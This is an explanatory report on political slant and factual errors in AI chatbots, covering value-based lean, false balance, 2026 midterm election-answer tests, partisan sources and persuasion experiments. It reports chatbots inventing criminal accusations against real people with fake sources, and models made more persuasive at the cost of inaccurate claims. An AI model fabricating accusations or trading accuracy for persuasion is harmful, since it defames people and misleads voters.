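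Whether harmlessness favours the left depends on who counts as a victim. Someone who believes that a fetus is a person will see abortion as a grave harm, so for them avoiding harm means supporting a ban. Supporters of strict sentencing can point to future victims of crime, while opponents can point to the harm done to prisoners and their families. Because both sides want to prevent harm, telling a model to be harmless does not tell it which side is right.

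The research on liberals and conservatives does not close this gap. It describes averages, and being open-minded does not make a person's view of tariffs correct. Places that already had better health or less inequality may also be more likely to elect left-leaning governments. Conservatives would probably choose other measures of success, such as economic growth or the cost of living, which Hagendorff leaves out.

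Hagendorff also concedes that companies' stated aims omit loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. This weakens the claim that a left lean is inevitable, because a company could add those values or tell a model not to choose between values. Google trains Gemini to avoid harm, yet The Washington Post found that it presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Hagendorff's argument is better at explaining why many current models lean left than at proving that all honest and harmless models must.

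### Is a different set of values a bias?

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) agree with Hagendorff that "bias" is usually the wrong word. They asked seven models to rank five moral values, and all seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The title quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's reply when they emailed him these early results.

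Neuman and colleagues use "bias" only for closed-minded or distorted judgement, such as unfairly relying on a stereotype. They distinguish it from "epistemic differences", in which people judge differently because they weigh ethical and political principles differently. A person who opposes a tax cut because it would increase inequality is not biased merely because someone else cares more about growth. By this standard, a chatbot that puts care before loyalty has a political outlook, which the researchers do not see as an error to correct.

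This is a useful warning against treating every disagreement as prejudice, but it doesn't make the outlook suitable for a product used by millions of people with different values. A judge may prefer one party's policies without being prejudiced, but people would still object if that preference affected a ruling. The distinction is also little help with one-sided answers that leave out relevant facts, which can mislead users whatever values produced them.

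The study's evidence for a liberal outlook is also uneven. On 12 established scales of political ideology, ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, while Gemini had no measurable lean. The researchers relied partly on the models' explanations of their own answers, which they admit may not reflect how the models work. They suggest that models approximate the view of an "every-person" with no class, race or gender, but they describe the training data as unrepresentative.

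### False balance and the conservative reply

A developer who tries too hard to avoid left-leaning answers may create false balance, which presents two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Suppose a student asks whether humans are causing global warming, and the chatbot writes one paragraph on the evidence that they are and another, just as long and confident, on the idea that the warming is natural. Each paragraph might accurately report what somebody believes, but the student would wrongly conclude that scientists are evenly divided.

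Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot that always includes every side may have to use worse sources. The popularity of two-sided answers could make the problem worse. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, answers with a short paragraph for each side most often won the approval of both camps. That format is fair for a question about the death penalty, but a company that rewarded it on every question would also get misleading answers about the climate.

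*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from scientific consensus when users express doubt, and found that they did not adopt false balance. But some kept to the consensus only by accident, and their resistance did not carry over reliably to later messages or other subjects. In Timoneda's study, Grok did retreat when answering climate sceptics.

Conservatives can reply that expert consensus may itself be slanted. Academics choose which questions to study, journals choose which results to publish, and a model trained on the published record may present the outcome as the whole truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own answer key could share this problem, because the literature as a whole may be skewed even if each paper is rigorous. Neuman and colleagues say that liberal ideas dominate academic ethics. Experts can also be too confident too early. In 2020,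 many scientists dismissed the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which several US intelligence agencies later judged the more likely origin.

This reply is much stronger in some fields than in others. Thermometers, satellites, ice cores and the physics of carbon dioxide all support the conclusion that humans are warming the planet, and political pressure on journals could hardly have distorted them all. The results of minimum wage studies depend more on researchers' choices, such as which regions to compare and for how long. Experts also have less authority when they move from facts to recommendations. A climate scientist knows more than most people about how much the planet will warm, but has no special knowledge of how much today's drivers should pay to limit it.

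A chatbot can take the reply seriously without giving every claim equal space. It can explain what kind of evidence supports a consensus, say how many independent sources agree, and mention informed dissent in proportion to its support. This approach would have meant admitting uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19 in 2020, but it would still mean giving a clear answer about the cause of global warming.

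### How to tell accuracy from slant

A tester has to separate an answer's factual claims from its value judgements before judging whether it is accurate or slanted. An answer about voter ID laws might say that they reduce turnout, that fraud at the polls is rare, and that the laws are unjust. The tester can check the first two claims against turnout data and court records, but the third has no agreed correct answer. If the chatbot calls the laws unjust without being asked, its answer is slanted even if what it says about turnout is accurate.

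For the factual claims, the tester needs true statements that liberals dislike and an equal number, of similar difficulty, that conservatives dislike. Suppose there are 100 of each. A chatbot that confirms 90 of each makes mistakes but favours neither side. If it confirms 95 of the truths that conservatives dislike and only 75 of those that liberals dislike, accuracy can't explain the difference. The tester should also include false claims, because a chatbot that agrees with everything would get a perfect score on true ones alone.

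A chatbot's confidence matters as much as its correctness. If ten studies of voter ID laws find a small fall in turnout and eight find none, "the laws reduce turnout" might be the best single guess, but it overstates the evidence. A chatbot that overstates weak evidence only when it helps Democrats is slanted, even if most of its guesses are correct. Researchers can also test for slant with invented claims about real parties. Because the chatbot cannot have any information about these claims, any consistent difference between parties in how readily it accepts them must come from something other than knowledge.

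The hardest part is agreeing on which answers are correct, especially if one side distrusts the experts. Researchers with opposing views could choose the data and methods together before anyone sees the chatbot's answers. If they cannot agree on how to measure the effect of voter ID laws on turnout, a neutral chatbot should report that disagreement instead of presenting either side's estimate as settled.

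## How do factual errors and slant combine in news and election answers?

Chatbots made many mistakes about the 2026 US midterms, but mistakes count as slant only if they favour one side. Most tests of election answers measured how often chatbots were wrong without checking whether the errors favoured one side.

### Why chatbots get facts wrong

A language model learns to write plausible text, and plausible text about an obscure fact can easily be false. Training data may contain the president's name millions of times but the name of a candidate for Wyoming state treasurer only a few times. A model asked about the treasurer's race can still produce a name that looks right.

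Developers often reward models for guessing when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20% chance of guessing a candidate's name correctly will average 0.2 points if it guesses and zero if it admits that it doesn't know. If each wrong answer cost half a point, guessing would average −0.2 points, and admitting that it doesn't know would score better. Most tests that developers use to compare models have no such penalty.

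Models can also give outdated answers. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) asked the models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. DeepSeek V4 Pro based a fifth of its English answers on past elections. Five of the six models said Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a problem with the signature on a mail ballot. The law allowed five calendar days for 2026, so a voter who relied on one of these five could have been two days late.

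Web search helps only if the model uses it and finds a good page. Answers that cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. A search can also introduce an error. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) found that a wrong congressional district in a ChatGPT answer came from myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and corrected the page.

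Models sometimes leave out correct information that they can give when asked directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identity document on the envelope, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail. Only 9 of the 36 answers to these questions mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot could count without them.

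### When an error favours a side

None of these causes is political in itself, but they can still produce a directional error, which is a pattern of factual errors that helps or harms one political side more than the other. To find one, a tester has to compare a chatbot's errors about each side's candidates.

Suppose a tester asks each of two chatbots 200 questions about Democratic candidates and 200 equally difficult questions about Republicans. Each chatbot gets 56 of the 400 answers wrong, and every wrong answer harms the candidate, for example by falsely reporting that the candidate has dropped out.

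| Chatbot | Wrong about Democrats | Wrong about Republicans | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 200 (14%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 14% |
| B | 14 of 200 (7%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 14% |

An ordinary accuracy test would give the two chatbots the same score, but only B favours a side. Its errors harm Republicans three times as often as they harm Democrats.

With 200 questions per party, a chatbot that is equally unreliable about both could easily show a gap of up to about seven points by chance. If B had made 25 errors about Democrats and 31 about Republicans, the tester could not have concluded much. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 14 points.

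The tester also has to record which party each error helps. If A's errors about Democrats had all flattered them, by crediting them with popular laws they did not write, and its errors about Republicans had all been damaging, A would strongly favour Democrats despite its equal error rates for the two parties.

A gap in answer quality between two parties' candidates can have more than one cause. Chatbots may give better answers about sitting members of Congress than about their challengers because more people have written about the incumbents. If one party has more incumbents in the test, answers about the other party's candidates will be worse overall even if the model has no political preference. This would still harm those candidates, but the developer would need to fix the model's sources rather than its opinions.

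Mistakes about voting procedures can favor one party even if they mention no candidate. Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail in recent elections, so they may lose more votes than Republicans if a chatbot gives mail voters a deadline that is too late. Other mistakes about mail ballots do less damage. Every model that de la Fuente and colleagues tested said, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled against this in 2025, but a voter who believed the chatbot would probably just write the date carefully.

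### What the midterm tests counted

Before the midterms, testers reported failure rates from 0% to 90%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as a failure.

The 0% comes from *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration. Researchers put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. They found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 responses in January and February 2026.

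The two rounds covered different questions and states, so they do not measure improvement precisely. During the second round, Google also began replacing many of its written summaries with plain lists of links, which contain few claims that could be wrong. The 0% figure also excludes omissions. When the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of its lists left out at least one declared candidate. The worst results came from Arizona, which had at least nine candidates at the time.

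The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger study from a consultancy founded by Democratic strategists. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, using questions that Google's autocomplete suggests. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including 5.9% that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

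Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Gardner. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers worked partly through the API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

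The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 12% of the chatbots' English answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9% in the larger study. Its total failure rate was 29%, but more than half of those failures were answers that had the basic facts right and left out something important. The institute also deliberately chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where chatbots were more likely to go wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

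All six models gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. Overall, 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers. This gap would be a directional error if Spanish-speaking voters favoured one party strongly enough, but their party preference varies by state and election.

For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 guides. Some guides listed elections that were not taking place. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri, and Amazon's Alexa included one for the New York seat held by the Democrat Chuck Schumer. In Wyoming, Claude listed two Senate candidates who were in fact running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

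In 48% of the guides, the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district. When it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides gave a wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) called the first figure "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but those guides omitted the district rather than getting it wrong. Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode did so least often, mainly because they usually named none.

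Testers should report wrong answers separately from missing ones, because a voter who is given no district can look it up, while one who is given the wrong district may spend time comparing candidates who will not be on the ballot. Most of the guides included a warning or a link to an official site, though often below hundreds of words of confidently worded text. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides while it dealt with the errors.

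### What the 90% failure rate means

Forum AI, a company run by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could fail because of a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. Bloomberg reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. Since nine in ten answers failed, more than half must have failed only because of their lean or their sources.

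Even 36% is much higher than the error rates in the other tests. Forum AI asked about political news as well as voting procedures, and a long answer about a campaign contains more claims that could be wrong than a short answer about a deadline. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a clear lean. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed.

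The 90% figure combines factual errors with slant, so it cannot show how the two are related. An answer about a Senate race that leans left and gets a date wrong counts as one failure, even though the wrong date may favor neither side. To find out whether errors tend to favor one side, a tester would have to record which side, if any, each error helped in the 36% of answers with factual errors.

### Did the errors favour a party?

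The main error rates in these tests do not compare mistakes about Democrats with mistakes about Republicans, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that chatbots misinformed voters in one party's favour.

The study for Innovating for the Public Good came close to having the right data. It covered every candidate in its 63 races, so the researchers could sort the errors by party and compare opponents in the same race. But their questions about attacks on candidates covered only attacks on Democrats, in ten of the closest races. Those questions could show whether chatbots repeat false claims about Democrats, but the researchers would need matching questions about Republicans to tell whether chatbots treat the two parties differently.

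The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of misleading claims has a similar gap. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting, insecure voting machines and mail-ballot fraud. The models rejected the claims in 91% of their English answers and endorsed them in 1%. This is good evidence that the models resist some well-known falsehoods. But most of these claims have circulated mainly on the right since 2020, so a model that resisted only right-wing falsehoods could have scored just as well. A balanced test would include false election claims that appeal to the left.

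The models did worse on claims that fact-checkers had covered less, and five of the six did not reject a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. A flat rejection would not necessarily have been better, since an illegal ballot-collection scheme run by an operative for the Republican candidate led the state to order a new congressional election in 2019. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories spread by foreign governments about three-quarters of the time.

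States United tested whether Google gave different information to people with different views, using an account with a history of visiting sites that question election results. Google's change of format spoiled the comparison, because this account received only lists of links. Those lists averaged 0.8 links to unreliable or mixed-quality sites, compared with 0.7 for an anonymous user who also got only links, a difference too small to mean much.

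Chatbots' election answers may be most clearly unfair to candidates outside the two main parties. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running. A comparison of errors about Democrats and Republicans would not include this omission.

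An earlier test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), did rate accuracy and bias separately. Testers found many inaccurate answers but rated only a small portion as biased. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The models in that test are now obsolete, and bias visible in one answer is different from a pattern of errors across hundreds.

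Researchers at MIT are also studying what chatbots told voters in 2026. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they considered it too early to draw definitive conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy.

### True sentences from partisan websites

A chatbot can mislead a voter without making a factual error if it relies on a partisan source. Less than two weeks before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon.

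In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) found that The Beacon describes itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann, a Democratic House candidate. It was one of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race, all part of a network of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates said she did not know who was responsible.

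ChatGPT's sentence about McCann may well be true. If somebody publishes a long description of one candidate's plan and nobody does the same for his opponent, a search will find more detail about the first candidate's plan. The chatbot then presents a difference in publicity as a difference between the candidates. A user who checked the sentence against the Beacon would find that it matched, and might mistake the Beacon for an ordinary newspaper.

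ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half the total in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR asked only about competitive House races, so the network probably appears much less often in other political answers. Huo also reported that Google's products did not promote the sites, which suggests that a company can reduce the problem by choosing its sources more carefully.

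These answers favoured Democrats, but the slant may have come from the sites rather than from the model's own political leaning. Whoever ran the sites had produced material that ChatGPT's search could find. A Republican group could do the same, since campaigns already format some of their material to suit chatbots. Training the model to have more neutral opinions would do little to stop this.

How often chatbots cite partisan sites depends on the question. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked how to vote, 60% of the citations were to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits, and no model tended to cite partisan sources. In the study of 63 races, Gardner reports that partisan outlets accounted for 8.3% of citations when the questions repeated attacks on candidates. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4% on those questions.

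The answers in that study averaged about ten citations each. If answers to the attack questions had as many, even 8.3% would amount to nearly one citation of a partisan outlet per answer.

A source can be unreliable without being partisan. The Washington Post found that the Ballot Brief, which its owner produces largely with AI tools, was among the sites chatbots cited most often in their voter guides. The owner is a former executive of Rumble, which provides technology for Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He said that his site uses official sources and that he cares about accuracy. His background is a reason to check whether the site's mistakes favour Republicans, but it does not show that they do.

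### Summaries of news articles

A chatbot that summarises a single article should make fewer mistakes because it does not have to find its own sources. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning US outlets.

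A language model divided each summary into sentences and compared each one with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article did not confirm, often true background information. The model's judgements agreed with people's 94% of the time in a sample of 880 sentences.

Unlike the midterm tests, this study compared accuracy across political sides. In Edge, the article supported 88.5% of the sentences in summaries of left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. The differences in the other two browsers were also not statistically significant. The browsers therefore showed no sign of misreporting one side's news more often, but the study did not examine which party each error helped.

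The summaries were also less slanted than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a summary with less ideological bias, while about 95% of neutral articles got a neutral summary. But the browsers did not treat every kind of slant alike. Xia and colleagues also measured whether each article favoured or criticised each party, and how often the summary was more neutral:

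| Article's attitude | Articles | Summaries that were more neutral | Summaries per 100 that kept the attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 65 |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 67 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 59 |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 77 |

Suppose someone reads summaries of 100 articles that favour Republicans and 100 that criticise them. About 59 summaries from the first group will still be favourable, and 77 from the second will still be critical. Each summary that changes becomes more neutral, but the collection as a whole shifts against Republicans. For Democrats, the numbers of favourable and critical summaries stay almost equal.

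The researchers think this gap may reflect how the original articles express their attitudes. A summary can more easily drop a columnist's praise for a Republican senator's courage than the news that a court has ruled against him, which may still read as criticism. If so, the browsers are removing opinion and keeping facts, as a summary should. But this may not explain everything, because Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet softened both about equally often.

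An earlier study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), reported much worse results for AI answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

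The two studies tested different tasks. The broadcasters asked questions about the news, so the assistants had to find relevant reports, choose between them and combine them. The browsers only had to shorten an article that was already open. The broadcasters also ran their test in 2025, with older models and in 14 languages, whereas the browser study used only English articles.

The European journalists also judged whole answers, while Xia and colleagues judged individual sentences in summaries of about ten sentences each. If each sentence had an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, about 22% of the summaries would contain at least one contradiction. Errors probably cluster in the worst summaries, so the true share would be lower, and many of the contradictions were minor. Still, "82.8% accurate" and "45% with a significant problem" are closer than they look, though neither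 figure measures which side the errors favored.

### False accusations against conservatives

The most serious errors are false accusations against real people, which some conservatives regard as evidence of political bias. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025, saying its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and agreed to take his advice on reducing political bias in its AI.

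Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had generated false claims that he had committed sexual crimes, along with fake sources for those claims. He asked for at least $15 million. Google said that most of the suit's claims concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it had dealt with those errors in 2023. In November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit.

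That October, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google about Gemma, its model for developers. When someone asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an accusation from a 1987 state senate campaign and supplied links that did not support it. Blackburn had not run that year. She called the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but continued to offer it through the API. The company said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions.

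These accusations could do real harm, and the people accused have every reason to object to even one false statement, whatever the chatbot writes about anyone else. But showing political bias requires a pattern, which a few cases cannot establish.

One reason is that the public hears about only some of the errors. Starbuck and Blackburn had the means to discover what the models wrote, and a large audience when they complained. Nobody knows how many similar accusations chatbots have made against Democrats who never found out. Chatbots have also falsely accused people with no public political role. In March 2025, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons.

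Suppose a tester asks a model whether each of 100 politicians, 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, has been accused of a serious crime. None has, but the model invents accusations against three from each party. A conservative who publicised the three false accusations against Republicans would be reporting real errors, but would be wrong to conclude that the model was biased against Republicans, because it made the same number of errors about Democrats.

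The wording of the question may also have contributed to Gemma's answer. "Has she been accused of rape?" suggests that there was an accusation, and a model that tends to guess may invent one. A researcher testing for political bias would need to ask the same question about many comparable politicians from both parties, repeat it often enough to allow for chance, and count the false accusations against each party. If Gemma made clearly more of them against Republicans, that would strongly support Blackburn's complaint about a pattern.

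## Do slanted answers change what people believe?

A student who gets a slanted answer about voter ID laws might adopt its view, argue with it or forget it by the next day. Most experiments on the subject test chatbots that researchers have told to change people's minds, so they show how persuasive a model can be when used for that purpose. Fewer researchers have studied whether the slant of an ordinary answer, like the student's, has any effect.

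### Chatbots told to persuade

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, each person had a few rounds of conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, people who had favoured the other candidate moved about 10 points towards the one the model supported.

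These effects were larger than the usual effects of political advertising, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. But according to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

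Models were most persuasive when they argued with facts, or what looked like facts. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. In the election experiments, too, evidence about policy persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities.

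A chatbot that takes a side doesn't always change people's views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations changed how warmly people felt towards the parties, but not their positions on the issue. Most of these changes had disappeared a month later. The participants had picked an issue that mattered to them, which may have made their positions harder to shift.

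### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. That share usually fell when the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

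Other changes to the models had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained to predict persuasion | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

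The last two changes in persuasion could be due to chance. The third row shows that a developer can make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, so the trade-off is only a tendency.

With the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive settings would therefore expose a person to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and to roughly three times as many accurate claims as the average conversation.

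One explanation is that a model asked for many facts runs out of well-supported ones and uses inaccurate ones instead, which would make the errors a by-product of the method. Another is that false claims persuade better, perhaps because a model can invent what its argument needs. If so, telling a model to make things up should have made it more persuasive, but it didn't. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

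Errors are a problem for developers even if they are only a by-product. People in a nine-minute conversation can rarely check what they hear, so a false claim may persuade them about as well as a true one. If so, training that rewards only persuasion would not discourage false claims.

In the United States, Canada and Poland, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other candidate, even though the models had instructions to be truthful, Nature Asia reports. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge could be responsible. The training text might contain fewer accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates, or more false ones. The candidates might have made more false claims themselves, which the models then repeated. The people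 or software rating the claims might also have been stricter with the right.

The comparison between candidates cannot separate these explanations. It also covers only three elections, so the pattern may reflect Donald Trump, Pierre Poilievre and Karol Nawrocki more than right-wing politics in general.

### Models that nobody told to persuade

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, came closer to testing ordinary slant. Before Biden left the 2024 presidential race, they had 695 registered voters discuss his and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to support Biden. Another 240 voters wrote down their political thoughts without a chatbot.

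Each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after five exchanges. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the people who only wrote, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Neutral voters moved from 50 to 54.2 and Trump supporters from 8.1 to 10.6, while Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. If the conversations had simply made everyone less certain, Biden supporters should have moved towards the middle too.

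Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This sounds much more dramatic because they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a neutral person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter.

It is less clear that the models' slant caused the shift. Among neutral voters, Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the largest effect, as expected if slant were the cause. But it moved Trump supporters less than the other two models did, and GPT-4 Turbo, the least slanted, had the largest effect overall. Some Trump supporters moved further from Biden, including one who wrote that "the crap the AI spouted" had made them like him even less.

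Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose models whose survey answers were unusually liberal or conservative on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes. They told the model to argue for its side in some conversations, and only to stay on topic and behave naturally in others. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported a particular policy.

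Models that behaved naturally did not move the 1,523 participants towards the models' side. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way. Telling a model to argue for its side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

This suggests that people can talk to a model with a measurable slant without being affected, though the conversations may not have contained much slant. The researchers selected the models by their survey answers, which are a poor guide to how a model performs other tasks. They also recorded each person's view only as "support" or "oppose", which can miss a small change that Potter's 100-point scale would record.

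Another reason for caution is that all three models in Potter's study date from 2024 or earlier, and current chatbots differ widely in how slanted their ordinary answers are. The study shows that some models shifted voters slightly without being instructed to, but it can't establish how much today's ChatGPT or Gemini would.

### Noticing a slant and resisting it

Researchers can also study slant by adding it deliberately. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant, and assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans to one version. The participants used it to learn about little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. They also acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

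Participants from both parties shifted their budgets towards the model's slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points. The two versions used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one put more emphasis on security, for example, and the liberal one on fairness.

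Results on the little-known topics were less consistent. The liberal version did not increase support for the two policies that liberals usually favour, apparently because the neutral version had already increased it. An answer intended to be neutral can therefore move opinions too.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted version recognised the bias. They were influenced about as much as those who did not, so the experiment gives no evidence that noticing a slant protects people from it. But the groups were small, and Fisher and colleagues could not randomly assign who noticed. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons.

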